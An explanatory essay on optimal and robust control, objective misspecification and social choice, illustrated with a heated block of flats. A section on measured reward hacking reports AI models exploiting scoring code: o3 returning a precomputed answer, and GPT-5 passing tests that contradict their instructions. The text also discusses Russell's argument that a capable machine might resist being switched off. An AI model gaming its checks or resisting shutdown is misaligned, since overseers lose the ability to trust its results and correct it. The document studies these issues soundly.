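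With r = 1, P is 1.62 and the best gain is 0.62. With r = 10, P is 3.70 and the best gain is 0.27.

Minimising a stated cost produces the rule a = ke without assuming it in advance. The rule is negative feedback, since the controller responds in proportion to the error. If nothing disturbed the flats, the designer could work out all the adjustments beforehand, give the caretaker a timetable and get the same total cost. But when a tenant opens a window, the timetable is wrong and the feedback rule still works. Wiener's approach and the systems engineers' are compatible on this point, because the engineers' objective determines the gain of Wiener's loop.

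Suppose the flats have settled at 16 °C overnight and the controller starts at 6 a.m. With r = 1, it adds 4.9 kW at once, and the flats reach 18.5 °C by 7 a.m. and 19.4 °C by 8 a.m. With r = 10, it adds only 2.2 kW, and the flats are still at 17.9 °C at 8 a.m. and don't reach 19 °C until after 10 a.m. The flats eventually reach 20 °C either way, but the larger r keeps the retired couple cold for longer so that the landlord's boiler works less hard. It might suit the nurse, though, who has just come home from a night shift and wants quiet pipes.

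The equations give the best gain for any r, but somebody has to choose r. According to Obermayer and Muckler, a number of designers who used Kalman's software tried one set of weights after another until the result looked good. They quote two engineers who admitted in 1963 that "the real criterion of performance is judgment". These designers were using feedback themselves, since they looked at how the system behaved and corrected the objective, without having an exact objective for doing so. The formula in the final report was precise, but the designers had chosen its weights by eye.

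### Working out the objective from the behaviour

If a weight determines a gain, an observer might hope to work out the weight by watching the controller. Since P = 1/k and P² = P + r,

r = (1 − k)/k².

A caretaker who closes half the gap every hour has a gain of 0.5 and behaves as if r were 2. One who closes a quarter of it behaves as if r were 12, and one who closes all of it at once behaves as if adjustments carried no penalty.

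A caretaker with a gain of 1.5, whose flats overshoot but still settle, is harder to explain. The formula gives r = −0.22, which would mean that the caretaker preferred more adjustment to less. Every gain between 1 and 2 is stable, but none is optimal for any positive r. For example, gains of 1.5 and 0.5 both halve the size of the error every hour, but 1.5 takes three times as much adjustment, so anyone who wants to limit adjustment should prefer 0.5.

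Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed this backwards problem in general terms, seeking all the performance indices (objective functions) for which a given control law is optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had already solved some simple cases. Kalman assumed a linear system with one control, a state the controller can measure completely, and a quadratic cost. As Obermayer and Muckler summarise the result, a control law is then optimal if and only if adding the feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. Wiener had valued feedback for much the same reason, since it makes a ship's steering engine less sensitive to its load.

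Kalman's controllers act continuously, whereas the caretaker acts once an hour. If the caretaker could adjust the boiler at every instant, any positive gain in this loop would be optimal for some positive r, so the gap between 1 and 2 exists only because the adjustments are hourly. An observer therefore has to know how a controller works before inferring its purpose.

The answer also depends on which objectives the observer is willing to consider. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that if the cost may include a term that multiplies the state by the control, every linear system whose feedback depends only on its present state is optimal for some quadratic cost. For the caretaker with a gain of 1.5, one such cost is

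(a − 1.5e)².

The caretaker always sets a to 1.5e and so gets a perfect score of zero. If the score used 2.5 instead of 1.5, a caretaker who always set a to 2.5e would also score zero, even though those adjustments would send the temperature out of control. Obermayer and Muckler had also noted that a suitable loss function can make even an unstable system "optimum". Such a loss function fits the behaviour exactly but doesn't explain it, because it just assumes that the caretaker wanted to do whatever the caretaker did.

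Even with a sensible cost function, the observer has to assume that the caretaker is choosing freely and well. A caretaker who uses a gain of 0.5 may never have tried another. One who works from hour-old readings has to make gentler adjustments to keep the loop stable, and an observer who doesn't know about the delay could mistake the gentleness for concern about the boiler.

Obermayer and Muckler wanted to use the backwards problem to find out what people are trying to achieve when they steer a machine. They computed weights from existing mathematical models of human operators, but the data were inconclusive and some of the models did not fit the theory. They also describe a 1960 study by Leonard, who compared such models with the smallest mean squared error the same kind of model could achieve. Trained people often came close to that minimum, but not when controlling the ailerons, which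 roll an aircraft, in a simulated chase in an F-80 fighter. They were deliberately controlling the ailerons loosely so that they could concentrate on pitch. Someone who looked only at the ailerons would have wrongly concluded that they were poor pilots or did not mind missing.

An observer can still learn something from behaviour. If the caretaker's gain falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after the landlord complains about repair bills, the observer can reasonably conclude that the caretaker now cares more about the boiler, but that conclusion draws on a good deal of other knowledge. The reward functions that AI developers fit to people's choices raise the same difficulty. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that the optimisation methods came from control theory, where success can be clearly defined.

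### Optimal but fragile

An optimal controller is optimal only for the system its designer described, but if it can measure the whole state, it can tolerate sizeable errors in that description. In the hourly loop, the best gain is never above 1, and the loop settles at any gain below 2. The temperature would therefore still settle if a kilowatt warmed the flats almost twice as much as the designer thought.

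Engineers call this kind of allowance a *gain margin*. Bernhardsson and Åström give a margin from half the designed strength to infinity for optimal controllers that act continuously and measure everything. Postlethwaite (2000), a control engineer, explained in an email that controllers that act at intervals approach this margin as the intervals get shorter.

Most controllers can't measure everything. The controller in the block has a thermometer in the hall and would have to estimate the temperature on the top floor. The usual tool is the *Kalman filter*, which Kalman published in 1960. It predicts the next reading from a model of the system, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and uses part of the difference to correct its estimate. This correction is again feedback, and the filter also minimises a mean squared error. Kalman once told Bernhard or Deschamps, "Take the Kalman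 filter, which, as everybody knows, was invented by Wiener".

For a linear system with bell-curve noise and a quadratic cost, an engineer can compute the best estimate and the best gain separately, then combine them. Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that no other controller working from the same readings has a lower expected cost. The combination is called linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG. It remained unclear whether LQG kept any of the safety margins.

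Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered this with one of the shortest abstracts in engineering: "There are none." John Doyle, who did the work for Honeywell, gave an example with two state variables, only one of which the controller can measure. Let q be the weight on errors compared with effort, and let σ now stand for the strength of the random disturbances. Doyle defines

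f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The designer assumes that the actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands, has a strength of exactly 1. If its actual strength is m, the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q and σ both equal to 60, f and d are both 10, so an actuator that is just over 1% too strong makes the system unstable. With q and σ at 9,600, an excess of just over 0.01% is enough. An actuator that is too weak can also make the system unstable, and the shortfall the system can tolerate likewise shrinks toward zero as q and σ grow.

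The controller does have the lowest expected cost when m is 1, but that cost does not account for what happens when m is 1.02. Engineers who raised q to get more accuracy made the problem worse. Doyle noted that many of them had thought such changes would make a design less sensitive. He advised testing the margins of every design, as engineers had done before optimal control.

The longer-term answer was *robust control*, in which the designer specifies a range of possible systems and looks for a controller that works for all of them. Suppose that a kilowatt is normally worth half a degree in the block, but could be worth anything from a quarter of a degree to a full degree, depending on the windows and radiators. With m as the ratio of the actual effect to the normal one, m lies between 0.5 and 2, and

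next error = (1 − km) × present error.

If the designer considers only the normal case and ignores the cost of adjustment, the best gain is 1, which removes the whole error in an hour. But when m is 2, the error changes sign every hour without shrinking, so flats that start at 18 °C go to 22 °C, back to 18 °C, and so on. A gain of 0.8 is safer because the error shrinks every hour, to 60% of its size at either end of the range and to less than that in between. In the normal case, though, a fifth of the error remains after an hour.

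One branch of robust control, called H-infinity, minimises the greatest amplification that any disturbance can receive, whereas LQG minimises an average. In a paper submitted in 1988, Doyle and his co-authors described LQG as heavily studied in the 1960s and H-infinity as still in development.

Robust control compensates for a weak specification by requiring the designer to state both an objective and how wrong the model could be. If a kilowatt actually changed the temperature by 1.3 degrees, which is outside the stated range, even the gain of 0.8 would produce growing swings.

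### An error the controller cannot see

None of these designs would help the people on the top floor, whose flats are still at 16 °C when the hall is at 20 °C. The controller computes an error of zero, just as it would if every flat were warm, so a better gain, a different r or a wider range for m can't fix this.

Somebody could add another feedback loop around the thermostat. Suppose the caretaker measures the temperature on the top floor every day and turns up the dial in the hall by half of any shortfall from 20 °C. The dial goes up by two degrees on the first day, by one on the next, and so on until the hall is at 24 °C and the top floor at 20 °C. This feedback corrects the thermostat's goal, but it works only because someone has decided that the top floor should be at 20 °C and measures the temperature there.

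The new loop can't correct that decision, just as the thermostat couldn't correct the old one, because feedback alone corrects only departures from a goal. The caretaker's thermometer now reads 20 °C on the top floor every day, and will keep doing so no matter how uncomfortable the ground floor is at 24 °C.

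## What happens to a need the objective leaves out

When the caretaker turns the hall up to 24 °C to warm the top floor, the ground floor overheats because nobody has made its comfort part of the goal. Leaving a need out of an objective does not always harm it. Heating a cold flat also dries the bathroom walls, even if reducing damp is not part of the goal. The harm comes when the need competes with the objective for the same heat, money or time. The amount of harm depends on how far the controller gets before somebody notices and can stop it, which was Wiener's central concern in his 1960 warning.

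### The bottle factory and the war game

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM.

A simple program of this kind gives numerical weights to factors such as captured pieces and freedom to move, then picks the legal move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the wins. Samuel chose the factors but not the final weights, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training the program could beat him. Wiener thought people might not understand how such a machine reached its decisions until long after it had carried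 them out.

In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a month and customers buy 60,000. After six months, 240,000 unsold bottles are sitting in the warehouse. The machines have worked properly and the bottles are sound, but the owner left sales out of the objective.

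Wiener's war game example shows the same mistake with worse consequences. He expected that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Programmers would have to train it on a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the country.

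In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener warned that the criterion for winning must be "what you really want and not a formalization of what you want". No programmer could meet that demand literally, since any criterion in a program is a formalisation. More practically, Wiener proposed machines that would work out what would happen if somebody pressed the button in many different circumstances and show people when not to press it, rather than machines that decide when to press it.

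Wiener also drew on old tales about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained that such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The parents had not made their son's survival a condition of the wish, and Wiener expected automation to follow instructions just as literally.

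Wiener's other tales fit less well. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* threatens the fisherman out of resentment after centuries in a jar, not because he takes anyone's words too literally. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he makes two mistakes, either of which would have done little harm alone. He doesn't tell the broom to stop when the tub is full, and he has forgotten the spell that would stop it.

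### When people cannot interfere in time

Wiener's best-known sentence applies only to machines like the apprentice's, with which people cannot efficiently interfere once they have started them, because the machines act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time. Wiener wrote that people who use such a machine need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". People often quote only the end of the sentence, which makes it seem to demand perfect objectives for every machine. The full sentence does not demand this of a thermostat, which a landlord can set badly in October and correct in November.

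The condition is about information as much as power. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with tabes dorsalis, who falls because he lacks sensation, not strength. An operator with a working off switch may not know to use it until it is too late. The bottle manufacturer could have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, but did not know he needed to.

Wiener thought much of the danger came from people and machines working on different time scales. A machine that works much faster than its operators does not "gear together" with them, and they may react too late, like a driver who hits a wall before reaching the brake. If a machine does harm at a steady rate, the damage is roughly that rate multiplied by the time people take to notice and act. Halving the delay therefore helps as much as halving the rate, provided that people can undo the damage. Wiener saw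 the same difficulty when people were faster than the process they worked with. He thought fifty years in science were like a day in a person's life, so a scientist could check only in part whether the work was serving its intended purpose.

Wiener returned to this in 1964. He argued that people usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with their expectations, so that "the feedback goes through us" and they can turn back. If engineers build all the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they have to foresee every step. He said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

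Wiener also argued that vague or partial purposes had done little damage in the past because people lacked the technical means to carry them out fully. This "human impotence" had shielded them from their own folly. In the block of flats, a landlord with a feeble boiler can adopt a bad heating policy without overheating anyone. By this argument, a more powerful machine needs a better statement of purpose, even if the old statement has caused no trouble for years.

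### Samuel's rebuttal

Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the sentence more fully, including Samuel's claim that, "Wiener to the contrary," nothing comes out that was not put in.

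Samuel was right that a machine needs no will of its own, and Wiener had invited the reply by crediting machines with originality and filling the article with genies. But the bottle factory has no will either, and it fills the warehouse by following the owner's instruction exactly. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even explain how, since a plan to make as many bottles as possible includes making the ones that nobody will buy. Samuel was explaining where a machine's behaviour comes from. Because a programmer can be the source of a result and still be surprised by it, that explanation doesn't settle Wiener's question, which was whether people can foresee the behaviour, or at least notice it in time.

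Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger lay in machines that embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which he thought still held. That view seems compatible with the fears he criticized, because a factory that overproduces on its owner's orders is a good example of a shortcoming embodied in a machine.

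Part of the quarrel came from the mood of the time. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Hong, a historian of science, places Wiener's article among the fears of the 1960s that machines would dominate people. The passages on slaves and masters belong there, but not the bottle factory example, which is the part later researchers expressed in mathematics.

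### Russell's standard model

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell calls the engineers' arrangement the *standard model*: people build machines that optimise, give them an objective, "and off they go". He finds the same arrangement in control engineering, operations research, statistics and economics. The controller that trades discomfort against wear on the boiler is an example.

The standard model defines a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives. Russell objects that a machine can meet this definition perfectly and still be a disaster for the people who built it. If they have given it the wrong objective, making it more capable makes things worse. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the model "a mistake" that comes from taking a reasonable definition of human intelligence and applying it to machines. The definition is reasonable for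 people because, in pursuing their own objectives, they are at least pursuing something they want.

Russell relies on Wiener's sentence but shortens it. The quotation in *Human Compatible* keeps the condition that people cannot interfere with the machine, but an ellipsis replaces Wiener's reason, which was that the machine's action is fast and irrevocable. Russell's reason is that a machine more intelligent than its operators might prevent them from interfering. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argues that switching off a superintelligent machine "won't work". In 2022 Russell wrote of machines that take "preemptive steps" to make sure they achieve the stated objective.

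This extends Wiener's warning to a new case, which needs its own argument. An owner can lose control of a bottle factory because it runs fast and is badly monitored. To resist being switched off, a machine would have to predict that its operators might do it, recognize that this would affect its objective and have some means of stopping them. Evidence that a system is fast and hard to follow is therefore not evidence that it will resist correction, or vice versa.

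Russell's everyday example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is to maximise clicks, it can show people things they like. Russell argues that it can also change the people, because users with more extreme political views click more predictably. The users' existing opinions are a need that the objective leaves out. The mechanism is plausible, but Russell also blames it for a resurgence of fascism and the weakening of democracies, which is a lot to attribute to one objective function when so much else was happening in politics.

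Russell also accepts that the standard model is sometimes adequate where people can specify everything they care about within the machine's scope of action, as on a Go board. Where they can't, Russell considers it irrational to deploy a machine with a fixed objective that may well diverge from their own, and proposes machines that stay uncertain about the objective. Without Wiener's condition, Russell's objection to fixed objectives would also apply to most thermostats. People reasonably accept a thermostat that ignores damp because they can turn it down.

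### Ten units of warmth and fresh air

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission must do harm. In their model, a person's welfare is a continuous function of L features of the world, called attributes, and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so increasing some attributes can require reducing others, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. A robot receives a fixed objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and that rises with each one included. The robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible score.

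Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

For a small case, suppose that a block of flats has ten units of effort to divide between warmth, w, and fresh air, a, and that neither can fall below zero. The tenants' welfare is

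√w + √a,

so the first units of each are worth the most. An even split gives 2√5, or 4.47, which is the best possible. If the objective mentions only warmth, the controller moves every unit to warmth. Welfare is then √10, or 3.16, and there is no fresh air at all.

The table follows a controller that starts with two units of warmth and keeps adding more.

| Warmth | Fresh air | Tenants' welfare |
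| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the incomplete objective is a good one, because the flats were cold and needed warmth. Anyone who judged it by its early results would have approved it. Welfare rises until the split is even, then falls, and at eight units it is back where it started. The last unit does more damage than the previous four combined, because it removes the last of the air.

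Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their first theorem does not by itself show that the outcome is bad. If the tenants valued warmth and air equally and could swap one for the other without limit, their welfare would be w + a. It would be 10 however the controller divided the units, so leaving air out of the objective would not lower it.

Their second theorem gives the exact condition for serious harm. For every level of welfare, the set of achievable states that are at least that good must be closed and bounded (*compact*, in mathematical terms). Roughly, this means that no amount of one good thing can make up for an unlimited loss of another. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective can push welfare as low as one likes, provided that the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. The converse also holds.

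Square roots can't illustrate this, because they stop at zero. So let negative amounts of air stand for air that is actively harmful, and let welfare be

−2^(−w) − 2^(−a).

Warmth and air must still add up to ten (w + a = 10), and an even split gives a welfare of −0.06. If air can fall to −5, the controller raises warmth to 15, and welfare falls to −32. If air can fall to −10, welfare falls to −1,024. Each further one-unit fall in air doubles the harm, while the extra warmth adds almost nothing to welfare.

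Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. With 5 of each, welfare is 20. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement quality alone, it is highest with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, which lowers welfare to 14.1. When the site started with plenty of diversity and well-being, they found that welfare eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

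The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumptions. In the model, every attribute competes with every other, whereas in a real building, insulating the roof gives more warmth for less gas. Such easy improvements eventually run out, and the theorem concerns what happens after that. The assumption that more is always better is harder to defend for a heating system. Nobody wants a flat at 40 °C, and a thermostat set to 20 °C stops adding heat when the flat reaches that temperature. But the landlord's formula also rewards every kilowatt saved, without limit, so the theorem is a better guide to that half of the formula than to the half with a target temperature.

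### Harm from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the machine brings them about. A robot with random, untrained controls will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective is dangerous, because the world that scores highest on it may look nothing like the present one. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the results of these two robots, and therefore is worse than what an untrained machine would produce.

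Under their conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe when a sufficiently capable agent pursues it. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They measure that information in bits, whether the objective is learned from data or written by hand. A company that learns an objective from people's choices needs a record of those choices with at least as many bits as the objective must contain.

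Their example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the utility keeps the grid it has. Even random changes would do little damage, since writing a change that the engineers will accept takes some skill. The danger comes from an agent that is very good at raising a score based on power cuts and simulated tests.

Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective afterwards. Their result applies in the limit of great capability, and it doesn't measure how close any existing system is to that limit.

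### How often AI systems exploit the score

Programming tasks are a good place to measure reward hacking, because researchers can compare a program's score with what the program was supposed to do. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for runs in which OpenAI's model o3 had raised its score by exploiting the scoring code or the set-up. METR found this in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a large set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a smaller set of research engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it instead found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that answer.

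METR suggested that the rates differed so much because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. If so, a rate of reward hacking depends on the test as well as the model, so it makes little sense to quote one number for the model alone.

Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini took a more controlled approach in *ImpossibleBench*, published in October 2025. They altered the automatic tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so any solution that passed had departed from the instructions. On one version, built from real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

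That figure is high partly because the researchers had made cheating the only way to pass, so it does not mean that GPT-5 cheated on three-quarters of ordinary work. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and neither set of rates can be assumed to hold for their successors. The two studies show that capable systems sometimes do what the bottle factory did, and that the frequency depends heavily on what the score leaves open.

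### What protects a missing need

The simplest protection is a constraint. If the landlord requires at least three units of fresh air, the controller that maximises warmth stops at seven units. Welfare is then 4.38, close to the best possible 4.47. The tenants get exactly three units of air, because the controller always goes to the limit. A constraint works well when somebody knows about the need, can measure it and sets a reasonable minimum.

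Reserving units for air does nothing for a need nobody has named. Suppose the ten units also have to cover quiet, which the tenants value in the same way. If three units are reserved for air and the objective still includes only warmth, quiet falls to zero. Wiener made the same point about failsafe devices, which are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised. Engineers can design a pump to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding because they already know that pumps can explode.

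In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to nearly zero. Such a limit on what a system can see blocks even exploits the designer has not thought of. But hiding the tests also made legitimate work harder for the models.

Another approach is to limit how hard the machine optimises. In the warmth example, a boiler too small to go beyond eight units would leave the tenants no worse off than they were at two. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The right amount is hard to find. If the tenants had started with an even split, any move toward warmth would have hurt them, and a limit of eight units would have been too high. This approach suits cases where the starting position is poor and the objective at least points in a useful direction.

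A designer can also penalise change itself, an approach researchers call impact avoidance. Suppose the controller gains one point for each unit of warmth and loses two for each unit by which fresh air departs from its starting level. It will then leave the air alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their model as support for this approach. But the penalty preserves a bad starting position as well as a good one, so a controller that begins with two units of warmth and eight of air will stay there. The designer also still has to be able to refer to the air in order to penalise changes in it.

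Or the designer can score the machine's actions instead of their results, for example by training it to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues consider this safer, but point out that people want machines to find a cure for cancer because they don't know how to find one themselves, and a machine cannot learn how by copying them.

A stopping rule would have saved the bottle manufacturer, because a factory that stops whenever the warehouse holds more than a month's sales cannot build up six months of unwanted stock. The owner needs only one measurement that shows when production has gone too far, not a complete theory of the bottle trade. A target works similarly, since a thermostat set to 20 °C does not try to reach 21 °C. Stopping rules fail when the warning comes late or the instrument measures the wrong thing, as the thermometer in the hall did. If Russell is right, they would also fail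 against a machine that could prevent the stop.

Frequent correction relies least on the original objective being complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can gain from a robot with an incomplete objective by changing the objective at regular intervals, in response to the current state of the world. Suppose the block starts with eight units of warmth and two of air. After each unit the controller moves, the tenants say which they want more of, and the landlord makes that the objective, leaving out the other. They ask for air three times, and welfare rises from 4.24 to 4.38, 4.45 and then 4.47, when they ask the landlord to stop.

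Now suppose the controller moves eight units between one tenants' meeting and the next. The tenants ask for air, and by the next meeting they have ten units of air and no warmth, with welfare at 3.16. They then ask for warmth, and return to eight units of warmth and two of air. The block keeps swinging between the two, much as the heating did when the caretaker used old readings. The tenants' answers are as good as before, but the machine acts faster than they can correct it.

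Wiener favoured this kind of correction. In his plan for machine translation, an expert translator would act as critic, choosing among the machine's alternatives for single sentences instead of waiting for a finished text. He wanted doctors to stay involved in automated diagnosis for the same reason, and expected that a closed and permanent policy in a medical machine would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". The critic's work would never end, because conditions change and people have to reconsider even a good policy from time to time.

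Correction also requires that the people concerned survive the mistake. Tenants who meet every week can deal with stuffy rooms, but not with carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, which can kill them in a night. The block needs an alarm in every flat and a valve that cuts off the gas, both installed before the boiler is first lit.

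## Whether one objective can stand for people who disagree

Tenants who meet every week can correct a bad objective only if the meeting produces a better one. A vote on a single temperature usually does, and the landlord can enter the result directly into the controller, but a vote on whole heating plans may have no winner.

### Fifteen votes on a temperature

Suppose that fifteen tenants vote on the noon temperature. Five want 19 °C, five want 21 °C and five want 23 °C, and all of them like a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. In a vote between 21 °C and any other temperature, 21 °C would win by at least ten to five. The tenants who want 21 °C or 23 °C would prefer it to anything colder, and those who want 19 °C or 21 °C would prefer it to anything warmer.

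The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a vote of this kind always has a winner if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that each person has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three bears who must agree on how hot to make a shared pot of porridge.

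The average of the fifteen favourites is also 21 °C, but it is easier to manipulate. If the five tenants who want 23 °C claim to want 29 °C, the average rises to 23 °C, while the median stays at 21 °C. Minimising the sum of everyone's squared discomfort, with equal weights, gives the average, so tenants can gain by exaggerating.

If each flat has one vote, voting can't settle the disagreement between the retired couple, who want 22 °C, and the nurse, who wants 16 °C. Given any two temperatures in that range, the couple would vote for the warmer and the nurse for the cooler, so every vote would be a tie. The economist Hervé Moulin's solution was to add "phantom" voters with fixed preferences. If the lease adds a phantom who wants 18 °C, the preferences are 16, 18 and 22 °C, and the median, 18 °C, wins. This breaks the tie, but whoever wrote the lease has in effect chosen the temperature.

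### Three heating plans and no winner

Now suppose that the tenants have to choose a whole plan for the heating.

| Plan | Monthly cost per flat | Daytime noise from the pipes | Hours of heat a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | £60 | 45 decibels | 14 |
| Quiet | £80 | 25 decibels | 10 |
| Long | £100 | 35 decibels | 18 |

Five tenants are short of money and rank the plans by cost. Five work nights and sleep during the day, so they rank them by noise. Five are retired and rank them by hours of heat. Basic beats Quiet by ten votes to five, because it is cheaper and runs for longer. Quiet beats Long, because it is cheaper and less noisy. But Long beats Basic, because it is less noisy and runs for longer.

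This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each tenant ranks the plans consistently, but majority votes between pairs of plans don't produce a consistent ranking. If the landlord holds a vote between two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

Votes between 19, 21 and 23 °C cannot produce a cycle because nobody ranks the middle temperature last. Each of the heating plans is some tenant's last choice, so the tenants' preferences are not single-peaked on any common scale. But cycles need not be common. If three people ranked three plans at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, about 6%, would produce one.

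### Arrow's theorem

An objective function scores every plan, and scores cannot form a cycle. To derive one from the tenants' rankings, the landlord needs a rule that turns many rankings into one. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, set out conditions that such a rule might reasonably meet. In the form that is now standard, there are five:

- The rule works whatever rankings the tenants hand in (*unrestricted domain*).
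- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle (*social ordering*).
- If every tenant prefers Quiet to Long, so does the collective ranking (*weak Pareto*).
- No tenant's preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others want (*non-dictatorship*).
- The collective ranking of Basic and Quiet depends only on how each tenant ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of Long (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

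Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule for combining the rankings of two or more people meets all five.

Majority voting fails to produce a ranking when there is a cycle. The *Borda count*, which gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose that three tenants rank the plans Basic, Quiet, Long, and two rank them Quiet, Basic, Long. Basic gets 13 points and Quiet gets 12. If the two tenants move Basic below Long, Basic drops to 11 points and Quiet wins, even though they preferred Quiet to Basic all along and changed only where they put Long. They could do this on purpose. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have told critics who pointed out the problem that he intended the method for honest people.

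Relaxing the demand for a full ranking doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard considered rules that keep strict preferences free of cycles but allow A to tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. If the other conditions hold, every such rule gives power to a group whose members can each veto a collective preference.

The theorem shows that no method using only rankings can meet all five conditions however the tenants vote. It does not show that the tenants of a particular block will disagree in a way that causes trouble, or that they cannot choose a boiler. The political scientist William Riker went much further in 1982, concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. His conclusion follows only if the will of the people has to be a ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions, and independence in particular is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia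 of Philosophy notes that this condition would exclude voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when ranking Al Gore against George W. Bush in 2000, although Nader was on the ballot.

Discussion can also change the rankings before anyone combines them. If the tenants come to agree that cost is the main issue in choosing a plan, their preferences may become single-peaked even though they still want to spend different amounts. Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes has this effect.

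### Apples, pears and engineering criteria

In 1996 the engineer George Hazelrigg argued that the theorem undermined popular methods of designing by committee. He imagined a person who prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear and a pear to an apple. Given an apple, this person would pay a penny to swap it for a pear, another penny to swap the pear for an orange, and a third to get the apple back. He thought committees were normally in the same position, since "virtually all groups will have intransitive preferences".

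The trading story is a weak argument against committees, because a group can stop when it notices where its trades are leading, and tenants sign a heating contract only once. The following year, Hazelrigg proposed as a remedy that the project manager state one utility function for everyone to use in judging the design, and reward the engineers for using it. Like value-driven design, this removes the cycle by giving everyone the same function, but it makes the manager a dictator in Arrow's sense. The landlord could also rank the three heating plans consistently, but the tenants would be no better represented.

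Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that Arrow's theorem applies only indirectly to engineering. They argued that designers mostly combine criteria, not people's opinions, and that preferences on each criterion are usually single-peaked. For nearly every criterion, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better.

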